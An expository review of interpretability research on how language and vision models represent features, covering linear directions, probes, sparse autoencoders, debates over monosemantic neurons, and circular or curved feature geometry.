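The strong form says that all features a network uses are directions, and the weak form says that some are. Lee and colleagues collected supporting cases and counterexamples, including these:

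| Encoding reported | Feature | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 Small, Pythia |
| Direction | Liberal or conservative perspective | LLaMA-2, Mistral, Vicuna |
| Linear relation | Pairs often mentioned together, such as country and capital | GPT-J, OLMo |
| No linear relation found | Pairs rarely mentioned together, such as company and CEO | GPT-J, OLMo |
| Onion-like | Position of a token | Gated recurrent units |
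| Circle | Days and months | GPT-2 Small, Mistral |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia, LLaMA-3 |

The counterexamples refute the strong form if a feature must be a single line. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always answer that an exception wasn't one of the "some" features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one claim at a time. A researcher should name the model, layer, feature and dataset, and say whether the claim is that a linear probe can read the feature or that the model uses it.

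They credit the distinction between the two forms to Lewis Smith, who argued in 2024 that the strong form is probably wrong. Smith accepts the weak form, but argues that finding many directions does not show that everything a network knows has one. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player may have a mental picture of the board, but still has to choose a move using that picture. If this took a further representation, such as a stored rule, the player would need something to apply the rule, and so on. At some point the system must behave appropriately without representing how. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. It might prefer a move because a long search gave better results on average, without needing to represent the reason internally.

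Some readers replied that the strong form might still be true, with many directions standing for things people have no words for. This is hard to rule out, and Smith agreed that a claim about directions is separate from a claim about whether people can understand them. But he said that a mechanism that clearly does a job without using single directions would count against the strong form, and he cited the circular features as an example. A defender can also widen the definition, since Yao and colleagues point out that a linear feature can occupy a plane or a larger subspace. That would cover the weekday circle but not the onion-like code, where both tokens share one line.

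Directions are also easy for the next layer to use, which is a good reason to expect them where a network has to make a simple decision. This doesn't imply that the network represents everything else as directions.

The chess argument doesn't directly contradict the strong form, which is only about features that a network represents. But it undermines the common hope that a complete list of a model's directions would fully describe what the model can do, because a model could pursue a goal without having a direction that represents it.

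### What a successful probe leaves open

An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, or that the probe's label names the right property. Suppose that 90% of the true statements in a balanced dataset are about familiar facts and 90% of the false ones are about obscure claims. A probe that detects only familiarity will score 90% as a truth probe. To find out whether a probe detects truth or familiarity, a researcher has to test it on obscure truths and popular myths. Park and colleagues describe a similar risk with language. If French texts were more often about men, a probe for French could learn to rely partly on gender.

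A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous. The researcher may have chosen the wrong labels, as happened with Othello-GPT, or the information may be present in a form that only a non-linear probe can read well. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a non-linear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages.

The most strongly represented features also aren't necessarily the most important. Researchers often measure a feature's strength by how much of the variation among activations its value can predict. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to report two properties of a row of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs added up to an odd number. The networks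 learned to report both perfectly for new rows. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature predicted over 50% of the variation and the hard one only about 5%.

The network used both features. Adding or subtracting the difference vector for the hard feature flipped the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one, unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard answers also took a much smaller change than flipping the easy ones. If each feature has two equally common values, a tenfold difference in variance means the easy feature moves the activation about 3.2 times as far. The output layer can compensate by giving the hard feature's direction a weight about 3.2 times as large.

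Part of the bias came from the order of learning. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spread its variance over different patterns. When the researchers accounted for all these patterns and taught the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Features present in only 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Small transformers showed similar biases, but some image networks showed the opposite bias, representing shape more strongly than color even though color was easier to learn.

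These biases affect two popular methods for describing representational geometry. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the experiment, a plot of the top two directions showed two clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking whether they place the same inputs close together. By this measure, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar to one another.

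Lampinen and colleagues worry about a streetlight effect, in which researchers keep studying the features that are easiest to detect. Their extreme example of what this could miss is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computation is systematic, but every intermediate state is unreadable without the key. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and similar efficiency limits may push trained networks toward simpler codes.

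Interventions only partly solve the problem. Researchers usually choose which features to change using the same tools that favour strong features, so they may confirm that those features matter without ever testing the weak ones. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same behaviour, making one cause look like the only one.

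## Single neurons and learned feature lists as units of meaning

A probe can find only concepts that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. Another approach is to divide the model into units first and then work out what each one means. If every unit had one stable meaning, a complete list of units and their meanings would be the dictionary expected under the fixed-code view. The obvious units to try are the network's neurons.

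### The neuron for cats and cars

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually collect the inputs that give it the highest values and look for something those inputs share. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. Many of its neurons had an obvious meaning, such as a curve at a particular angle, but neuron 4e:55 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

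Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron responded to both cats and cars without detecting some subtle property they shared. When they adjusted the pixels of artificial images to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible, the images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The wiring also seemed to mix concepts. One layer had a neuron for cars alone, but the next layer spread the information about cars over several neurons that mostly detected dogs.

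They called such neurons polysemantic because each one responds to several unrelated things. They explained this by superposition, in which different concepts share a neuron. Cats and cars, for example, rarely appear in the same place in a picture, so a neuron that responds to both seldom causes confusion. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes these neurons as a major obstacle to the original project of explaining the network neuron by neuron. Researchers have also found neurons with mixed responses in language models and in brains.

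A mixed neuron is not proof of superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways mixed neurons can arise. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "cat" as (0.6, 0.8) and "car" as (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron is active for both because the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. But the layer has only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are at right angles, so this is not superposition.

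In both cases the meaning lies in a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 together might mean "chair". For several years, most work on the problem was a search for these combinations.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list of directions. Researchers run a model on a large amount of text, save its activations at one layer, and train the autoencoder to reproduce them.

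The encoder first calculates how strongly each entry is present in an activation h:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e)$$

Each row of W<sub>e</sub> works like a linear probe for one entry. The constant b<sub>e</sub> is usually negative for an entry that should respond rarely, so that ReLU sets weak readings to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active entries, each times its strength:

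$$\hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a penalty:

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The penalty is the sparsity constraint. Every active entry adds to it, so the autoencoder learns to use as few as it can. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and worse reconstructions. Researchers keep the decoder's directions at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the highest strengths.

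The earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0, 1) and "fox" at (0.6, 0.8) shows why the penalty is necessary. A mixture of "cat" and "dog" reproduces the fox's activation exactly, but its total strength is larger than that of "fox" alone, so its penalty is larger. An encoder that multiplies each reading by 5 and subtracts 4 finds the solution with the smaller penalty. Its results for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are −1, 0 and 1, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 1.

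The same encoder misses a fox at half strength. The activation is then (0.3, 0.4), all three results are negative, and the autoencoder detects no features. Any single-step encoder must trade off missing weak features against marking absent ones as present.

The entries in a learned feature list have no names when training ends. Usually a language model then reads the passages in which an entry was most active and writes a short label. The label is a guess, and it can be wrong even when the entry is useful.

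### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew script. They varied the number of features from about 2,000 to about 100,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Each feature generally seemed to have one specific meaning, although the neurons did not.

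Seven months later Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The longest list had about 34 million learned features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when the researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model's replies identified it as the bridge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, notes that the researchers also checked single neurons and found them harder to interpret than the learned features.

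An entry that becomes active for the same concept in English, in Japanese and in a photograph is good evidence that the model represents that concept in a stable way across contexts. It is weaker evidence about the list as a whole, which had large gaps. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Roughly two thirds of the entries in the longest list never became active. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them.

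### Why the lists disagree

If a model has one correct list of concepts, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn mostly the same entries. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by changing only the random starting weights. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the entries were shared between runs.

This doesn't prove that the entries are arbitrary. If the layer had about 440,000 real features and each run picked 131,000 of them at random, two lists would also share about 30% of their entries. But each list would then leave out about 70% of the features, so a missing entry would be only weak evidence that the model lacked the concept.

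The entries also depend on the length of the list. In the 512-neuron model, a short list had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A longer list had three, including separate ones for the letters and the digits. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued in 2025 that the entries do not become basic units at any list length. When they trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, it broke an entry for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

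Absorption is a more serious problem, and it results from the penalty. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). Because "short" begins with S, its full activation is (1, 1). Using both entries gives a penalty of 2. An autoencoder can instead learn one entry for "short" that points along (0.71, 0.71), which reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of only 1.41. The entry for "begins with S" then doesn't activate on "short", though it still activates on most other words that begin with S. Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

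In this example, the model's code for the first letter is the same in every word, and the exceptions come from the autoencoder. A researcher who trusted the label "begins with S" might wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the first letter of "short", or that its code for the letter depended on the word. Anyone using autoencoder entries to look for context-dependent concepts therefore has to rule out absorption first.

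Readable entries don't reliably show that a model has learned anything. The usual summary scores often fail to distinguish autoencoders trained on real models from ones trained on networks with random weights, possibly because text itself consists of many rare features that a random network largely preserves. Some entries from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but an average score over the whole list can't show which ones.

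### Tests of whether the lists are useful

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that features learned by an autoencoder did worse than an ordinary linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The tests included kinds of message absent from the training data. The probe was almost perfect. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples, and a combination of about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of message. The team decided to give autoencoders lower priority.

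AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues published in January 2025, compared ways of detecting and steering hundreds of concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. Difference of means, which needs labelled examples, was among the best methods for detection. Asking the model in the prompt worked best for steering. Autoencoder entries were not competitive at either task.

The comparison was partly a test of labels. An entry's label usually describes the texts that activate it, but a different entry may have more effect on what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied later in 2025 that steering with autoencoders improves two- to threefold if researchers first discard entries with little effect on the output. They found that this selection brought autoencoders close to methods trained on labelled examples. Some entries can therefore still be used to steer the model. But the entry that detects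 a concept may not be the one that produces it, which is a problem for anyone who wants one dictionary entry per concept.

Despite both results, the method keeps its main attraction: it can find concepts nobody thought to label, while a probe can only test for a concept someone has already chosen. Research has continued, and by 2026 Neuronpedia, a website that hosts these feature lists, had added a second large set from Google DeepMind, for Gemma 3, and one from Alibaba, for its Qwen models.

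### One rhyme in 23 pieces

Some properties may not suit a list of features. For example, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes a curve in a language model's activations along which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The curve runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire".

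A sparse autoencoder needed 23 entries to reconstruct this curve, and none of their labels mentions rhyme. Eighteen of the labels are about particular words or strings of letters, such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and names beginning with "Dor". The other five are about human evolution, the names for parties in legal opinions, boundaries between web-page tags, the sides of triangles, and sentences in which scientists introduce an experiment.

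The encoder's design helps explain why. With the settings in the fox example, an entry responds to an activation of length 1 only if the activation lies within about 37 degrees of the entry's direction. It would take five such entries to cover a circle, each responding to its own arc. Someone who read the five labels separately would not learn the order of the arcs or that they form a circle.

Even perfect labels would leave out how well each word rhymes, because that information is in the order of the points. Better labels would probably still help, and a careful reader of the 23 labels might notice how often "or" appears. Goodfire still considers autoencoders valuable for breaking a model into features without labelled data, and says that curves can be reassembled from their entries. It found the rhyme curve with a new method that it had not yet published, so outsiders could not tell how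 common such cases are.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. He argued that he and others had misread the early evidence and that most neurons do have one central meaning. Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

Cammarata had seen the images for neuron 4e:55 hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might have in common. He then saw a V shape almost at once, in the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to fox faces but not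 to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The pool table is better evidence than the cats and cars, because anyone can find something in common between two things after the fact. The V-shape account also predicts responses to objects that are neither cats nor cars, while the old account gives no reason for a pool table to activate the neuron. Cammarata also offers a new explanation for the neurons that responded to both cars and dogs. He counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose, such as facing a certain way, regardless of the object.

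But the V shape does not fully explain the artificial images in the 2020 paper, which contained whiskers and fur that a pure V detector would not need. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature underlying both. A good test would be to show the network plain V shapes, pointed cats and round-faced cats, and compare how strongly the neuron responds to each. If a pointed cat activated the neuron much more than an equally sharp V, "V shape" would be only part of the neuron's meaning.

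Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things too. His example is a language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would group unrelated things because they rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalization groups things because they are related, at least from one step to the next. The first and last things in a long chain could still look unrelated to someone who had not seen the steps between them.

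In another of his examples, a neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some web addresses encoded in base64 and some Bengali text. He decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". An explanation is more convincing when it also accounts for examples that first looked like exceptions.

On this view, a neuron's meaning is partly what it does. Hyperdimensional, a blog, quotes Cammarata as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns but now thinks of them as control flow, because a neuron's job is often to open or close the way for other parts of the network. The blog illustrates this change with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. But with enough effort, someone can probably find a link between almost any four things, so a proposed meaning needs testing on examples other than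 those that suggested it.

### Counting neurons with one meaning

In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of the much older GPT-2, as Willison describes in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The researchers tested each explanation by having a model use it to predict when the neuron would be active, but few explanations led to good predictions.

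| Model and year | Units examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable by the most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | About 90% with one main job, about 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The sample of 500 is large enough to give the 70% a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The change from 1.7% to 70% is much harder to interpret because the two projects measured different things. An explanation can correctly name a neuron's main topic and still predict its activity badly. Mowshowitz warns that the figures do not show a like-for-like improvement from 1.7% to 90%.

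Better tools account for some of the difference. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two years before Cammarata's essay. By automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. They did not settle whether neurons have single meanings, because even an excellent short description may cover only a neuron's strongest responses.

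The unit of counting also matters for Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. A neuron that is positive for legal terms and negative for cooking has two meanings, but it would count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one job each in only 81% of neurons. "One main job" also allows for small related offshoots, and the figures depend on the auditors' thresholds.

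Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, superposition would remain. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. Their output directions cannot all be perpendicular, so later layers would have to read overlapping signals. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that the vectors for different tokens also overlap in four families of models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, and that wider models have less overlap. Cammarata's evidence is about how a network assigns meanings to neurons, a narrower question than how it stores features in general.

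Autoencoder results don't easily settle the choice between the old and new readings of InceptionV1 either. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that autoencoders split some mixed neurons into cleaner parts, as one would expect if those neurons mixed unrelated features. But an autoencoder with a long enough feature list would probably also split a genuine V detector into pointed cats and pointed cars, just as one split base64 into letters and digits.

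### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he finds the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is the most direct challenge to the percentages, because if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning, the 90% depends partly on how broadly Cammarata defined a single meaning.

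Nanda's second objection is that even a correct label may describe only part of what a neuron does. In his deliberately silly example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs and far more groups of three or more, so researchers could label every neuron correctly and still not know which combinations matter.

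Other critics doubted that the essay establishes much. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because Hilton's concerns the whole computation and Cammarata's concerns the main topic of single neurons.

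Cammarata accepts some of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. He argues, more ambitiously, that each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword, so it may be easier to explain a whole network than to search it for one vague concept such as deception. The idea is plausible for strongly connected neurons. He also suggests, though he calls this highly speculative, that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs.

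He also calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it appeared before the technical paper that is supposed to contain the audits of language models. Until he and his colleagues publish that paper, other researchers cannot check the thresholds or relabel the same neurons to see whether they agree. On November 6, three weeks after the essay appeared, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *AI's black box may not be so black after all* that South African experts still considered the findings unverified.

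The rhyme example, which comes from Cammarata's own company, raises a further difficulty. He says that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. A neuron for words beginning with "Hor" or one for names beginning with "Dor" would easily pass his test. But a complete, correctly labelled list of such neurons could still omit the fact that the words lie along a single curve, ordered by sound.

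## Circles, curves and trees in trained models

Goodfire's rhyme curve is one of many cases in which related concepts form a shape that no single direction can capture. The best-studied example is the circle of weekdays. Counting four days past Friday on a circle wraps around to Tuesday, whereas on a line numbered from 1 to 7 it would give 9, which isn't a day.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

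In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that do not split into simpler ones. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can separate them into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent. Breeds of dog might never be active together, if each breed has its own direction and a text mentions one breed at a time.

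Weekdays on a circle fit neither description well. Put Monday at (1, 0) and space the other days evenly. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, so the two coordinates are not independent, and they remain dependent however the circle is rotated. The days also differ from the seven dog breeds, which each have their own direction, so that a probe for one breed gives a reading of zero for the other six. On the circle, a probe reads zero only along a straight line, which passes through at most two of the seven days, so it gives a non-zero reading for at least five. Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely each candidate fit them.

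The researchers found their candidates with sparse autoencoders. Because an autoencoder splits a circle among several entries, they grouped entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2 Small, three of the 1,000 groups each showed one set of dates in order around a ring: the weekdays, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the combined score. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had rings for weekdays and months. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their method had missed them.

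A circle would make calendar arithmetic simple. With Monday at 0 degrees and each day 51.4 degrees further on, Friday is at 205.7 degrees, or (−0.901, −0.434). Four days is another 205.7 degrees. To rotate a point by an angle θ, a network would compute

$$x'=x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$$

For Friday this gives (0.623, 0.782), which is Tuesday's position at 51.4 degrees. The total rotation is 411.4 degrees, but the full turn doesn't change the position, so it doesn't have to be subtracted separately.

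Engels and colleagues tested three models on questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a circle is not enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

To test whether the two better models used their circles, the researchers edited the activation for the starting day. They moved its point on the circle to the position for another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all the questions, so that only the circle still identified the day. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the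 point's angle. This is good evidence that the models use the circle to identify the starting day, but it doesn't show that they compute the answer by rotating the circle.

### How Llama adds six months to August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses ordinary addition. When asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

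They also found the circle of months in the activation for the starting month. The model combines that month with the number six at the last token of the question, in layer 18, but the circle for the answer does not reliably appear at that token until layers 22 to 25.

Swapping activations provided more direct evidence. The researchers took the part of the activation that carries the answer to "six months after August" and put it into an addition problem. The model then tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both forms, such swaps produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but the model gave different numbers for them after the swap, a difference that a rotation on a twelve-point circle would have erased. The reverse swap, from "6+8=" into a question about months, made the model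 answer February.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. For offsets of up to one full cycle, most mistakes came from questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as "two months after December". Rotation handles these like any other question, but a model that adds first needs an extra step to convert the sum. When the model gave a wrong month for a question such as "twenty months after October", it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of the swaps.

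The model does use circles for part of the addition, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 for weekdays or 12 for months. A circle of period 10 represents the last digit of the sum. A set of 28 neurons in layer 18 computes these sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Feucht and colleagues had to scale these circular signals to ten times their normal size to steer the answers, so the model may also rely on other information.

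The two studies are compatible because Engels and colleagues edited the starting day in early layers, before the model adds. A model could read August from the circle of months, convert it to 8, add, and convert the sum back to a month, so the shape of a representation can suggest an algorithm that the model does not use.

### Counting characters along a curve

Old emails and printed court rulings often break lines at a fixed width, and a model continuing such a text has to determine whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths, compare the total with the usual line width, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

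When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variation took six dimensions. Ten entries in a learned feature list covered the curve in overlapping stretches, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. A linear probe still predicted the number of characters so far almost perfectly, explaining 98.5% of the variation, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

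If the model stored the counts along a single line, the vector for 150 would be enormous compared with the vector for 1, because neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and still separates neighbours.

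A curve also makes it easier to compare the character count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the score would just be their product. A position 45 characters into a 50-character line would score 2,250, while the same position in a 150-character line would score 6,750, even though the second line has much more room left.

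Now suppose the count and the width both lie on a circle, with two degrees per character. A count of 45 is at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If attention first rotates every count by 10 degrees, these two line up exactly and their similarity is 1. The same is true of a count of 145 and a width of 150, but a count of 45 and a width of 150 have a similarity of −0.94. Attention can therefore use the same rotation to detect that five characters remain, whatever the width of the line.

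Several of Haiku's attention heads (the units that perform attention within a layer) rotate the real curve in this way, each with a different offset. One of them responds about equally when 5 or 17 characters remain, but the heads' combined output differs between these cases. In the circle example, a count of 20 in a 50-character line would still have a similarity of 0.64, so the signal is broad. Additional dimensions let the curve bend more and separate nearby counts better.

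Removing the six-dimensional part of the activation harmed the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. Replacing it with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line, which shows that Haiku uses the curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal follow-up, reports that learned features in open models also respond to limited ranges of positions.

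### Categories as corners and hierarchies as perpendicular steps

Some concepts form a tree. For example, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. In 2024, Park and colleagues extended their theory of directions to such cases. They represent each concept as a vector whose length matters as well as its direction, and a category as the shape with its members' vectors as corners. In the simplest case this shape is a simplex, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four.

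For trees, they show that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is perpendicular to the general concept's vector. In an invented example, "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1, 0), "bird" is (1, −1, 0) and "dog" is (1, 1, 1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal", and the step from "mammal" to "dog" is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to both "animal" and "mammal". Changing "mammal" to "bird" leaves the first coordinate at 1, so a model can switch from one kind of animal to another without lowering the probability that the thing is an animal.

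Park and colleagues tested this on 957 concepts in Google's Gemma model, using WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. The published version adds LLaMA-3. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same shapes appear without a meaningful category. In its experiments, random groups of words also formed simplices, and untrained output vectors had the same geometry after the rescaling that the theory requires.

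This objection is convincing for simplices. Any three points not on one line form a triangle, and any four not in one plane form a tetrahedron. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any small set of points forms a simplex. In a reply, Park mentions a more demanding prediction, that the vectors for words in a category should cluster near the corners.

The evidence for perpendicular steps is better. Some of the perpendicularity could come from the method, since every word used to estimate "mammal" is also an example of "animal". Park therefore estimated the vectors from separate parts of the data. The steps were still perpendicular with the real word vectors, but not with shuffled ones. Neither overlapping examples nor the large number of dimensions can fully explain this difference.

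### Where the shapes come from

Early word-vector models such as word2vec learned only from which words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that this is enough to produce circles and curves. The relevant quantity is approximately

$$M_{ij}=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

where P<sub>ij</sub> is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P<sub>i</sub> and P<sub>j</sub> are how often each occurs at all. The score is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Training finds vectors whose products match these scores as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

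Suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Placing spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1) gives exactly these scores as dot products. Any other exact solution is the same square, rotated or reflected. The seasons lie on a circle because their scores depend only on how far apart they are in the year.

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version. If the scores for a repeating cycle depend only on distance, the coordinates of the words are waves. The wave that repeats once per cycle produces a circle, and faster waves add ripples. For scores that fade exponentially with distance, the share of variation in the nth wave is proportional to

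$$\frac{1}{1+\pi^2\sigma^2n^2}$$

where σ is larger if the scores fade more slowly. The first wave is always the strongest. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, produces an open curve with ripples. These predictions closely matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of language models.

The months still formed a circle in the right order when the researchers deleted all the month-to-month scores, so the circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. The researchers left "May" out of this analysis. Many other words are seasonal and carry information about where the months belong. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", which helps to place both months.

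This explains why GPT-2 has a circle of months but can't do calendar arithmetic, since it could have learned the circle from word statistics alone. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry, including one among the chords in Bach's chorales. Karkada and colleagues did not explain trees, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that trees also arise from word co-occurrence. Simplices may have another source. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier work in which training networks to sort inputs into classes moved the classes to the corners of a simplex, and later work that found a similar structure in next-word prediction.

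The proofs apply only to models that give each word one fixed vector. In a transformer, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. The theory does not explain this change. Instructions in a prompt can also rearrange the representations of the weekdays.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest that curves are also useful to a network. If a network stores a value z along a straight line, a weighted sum of the coordinates can only rise or fall steadily as z increases. If it stores z as (z, z²), the weighted sum z − z² is 0 at z = 0 and z = 1 and highest halfway between, so a neuron in the next layer can respond to the middle of the range. This explanation and the one from word statistics could both be right.

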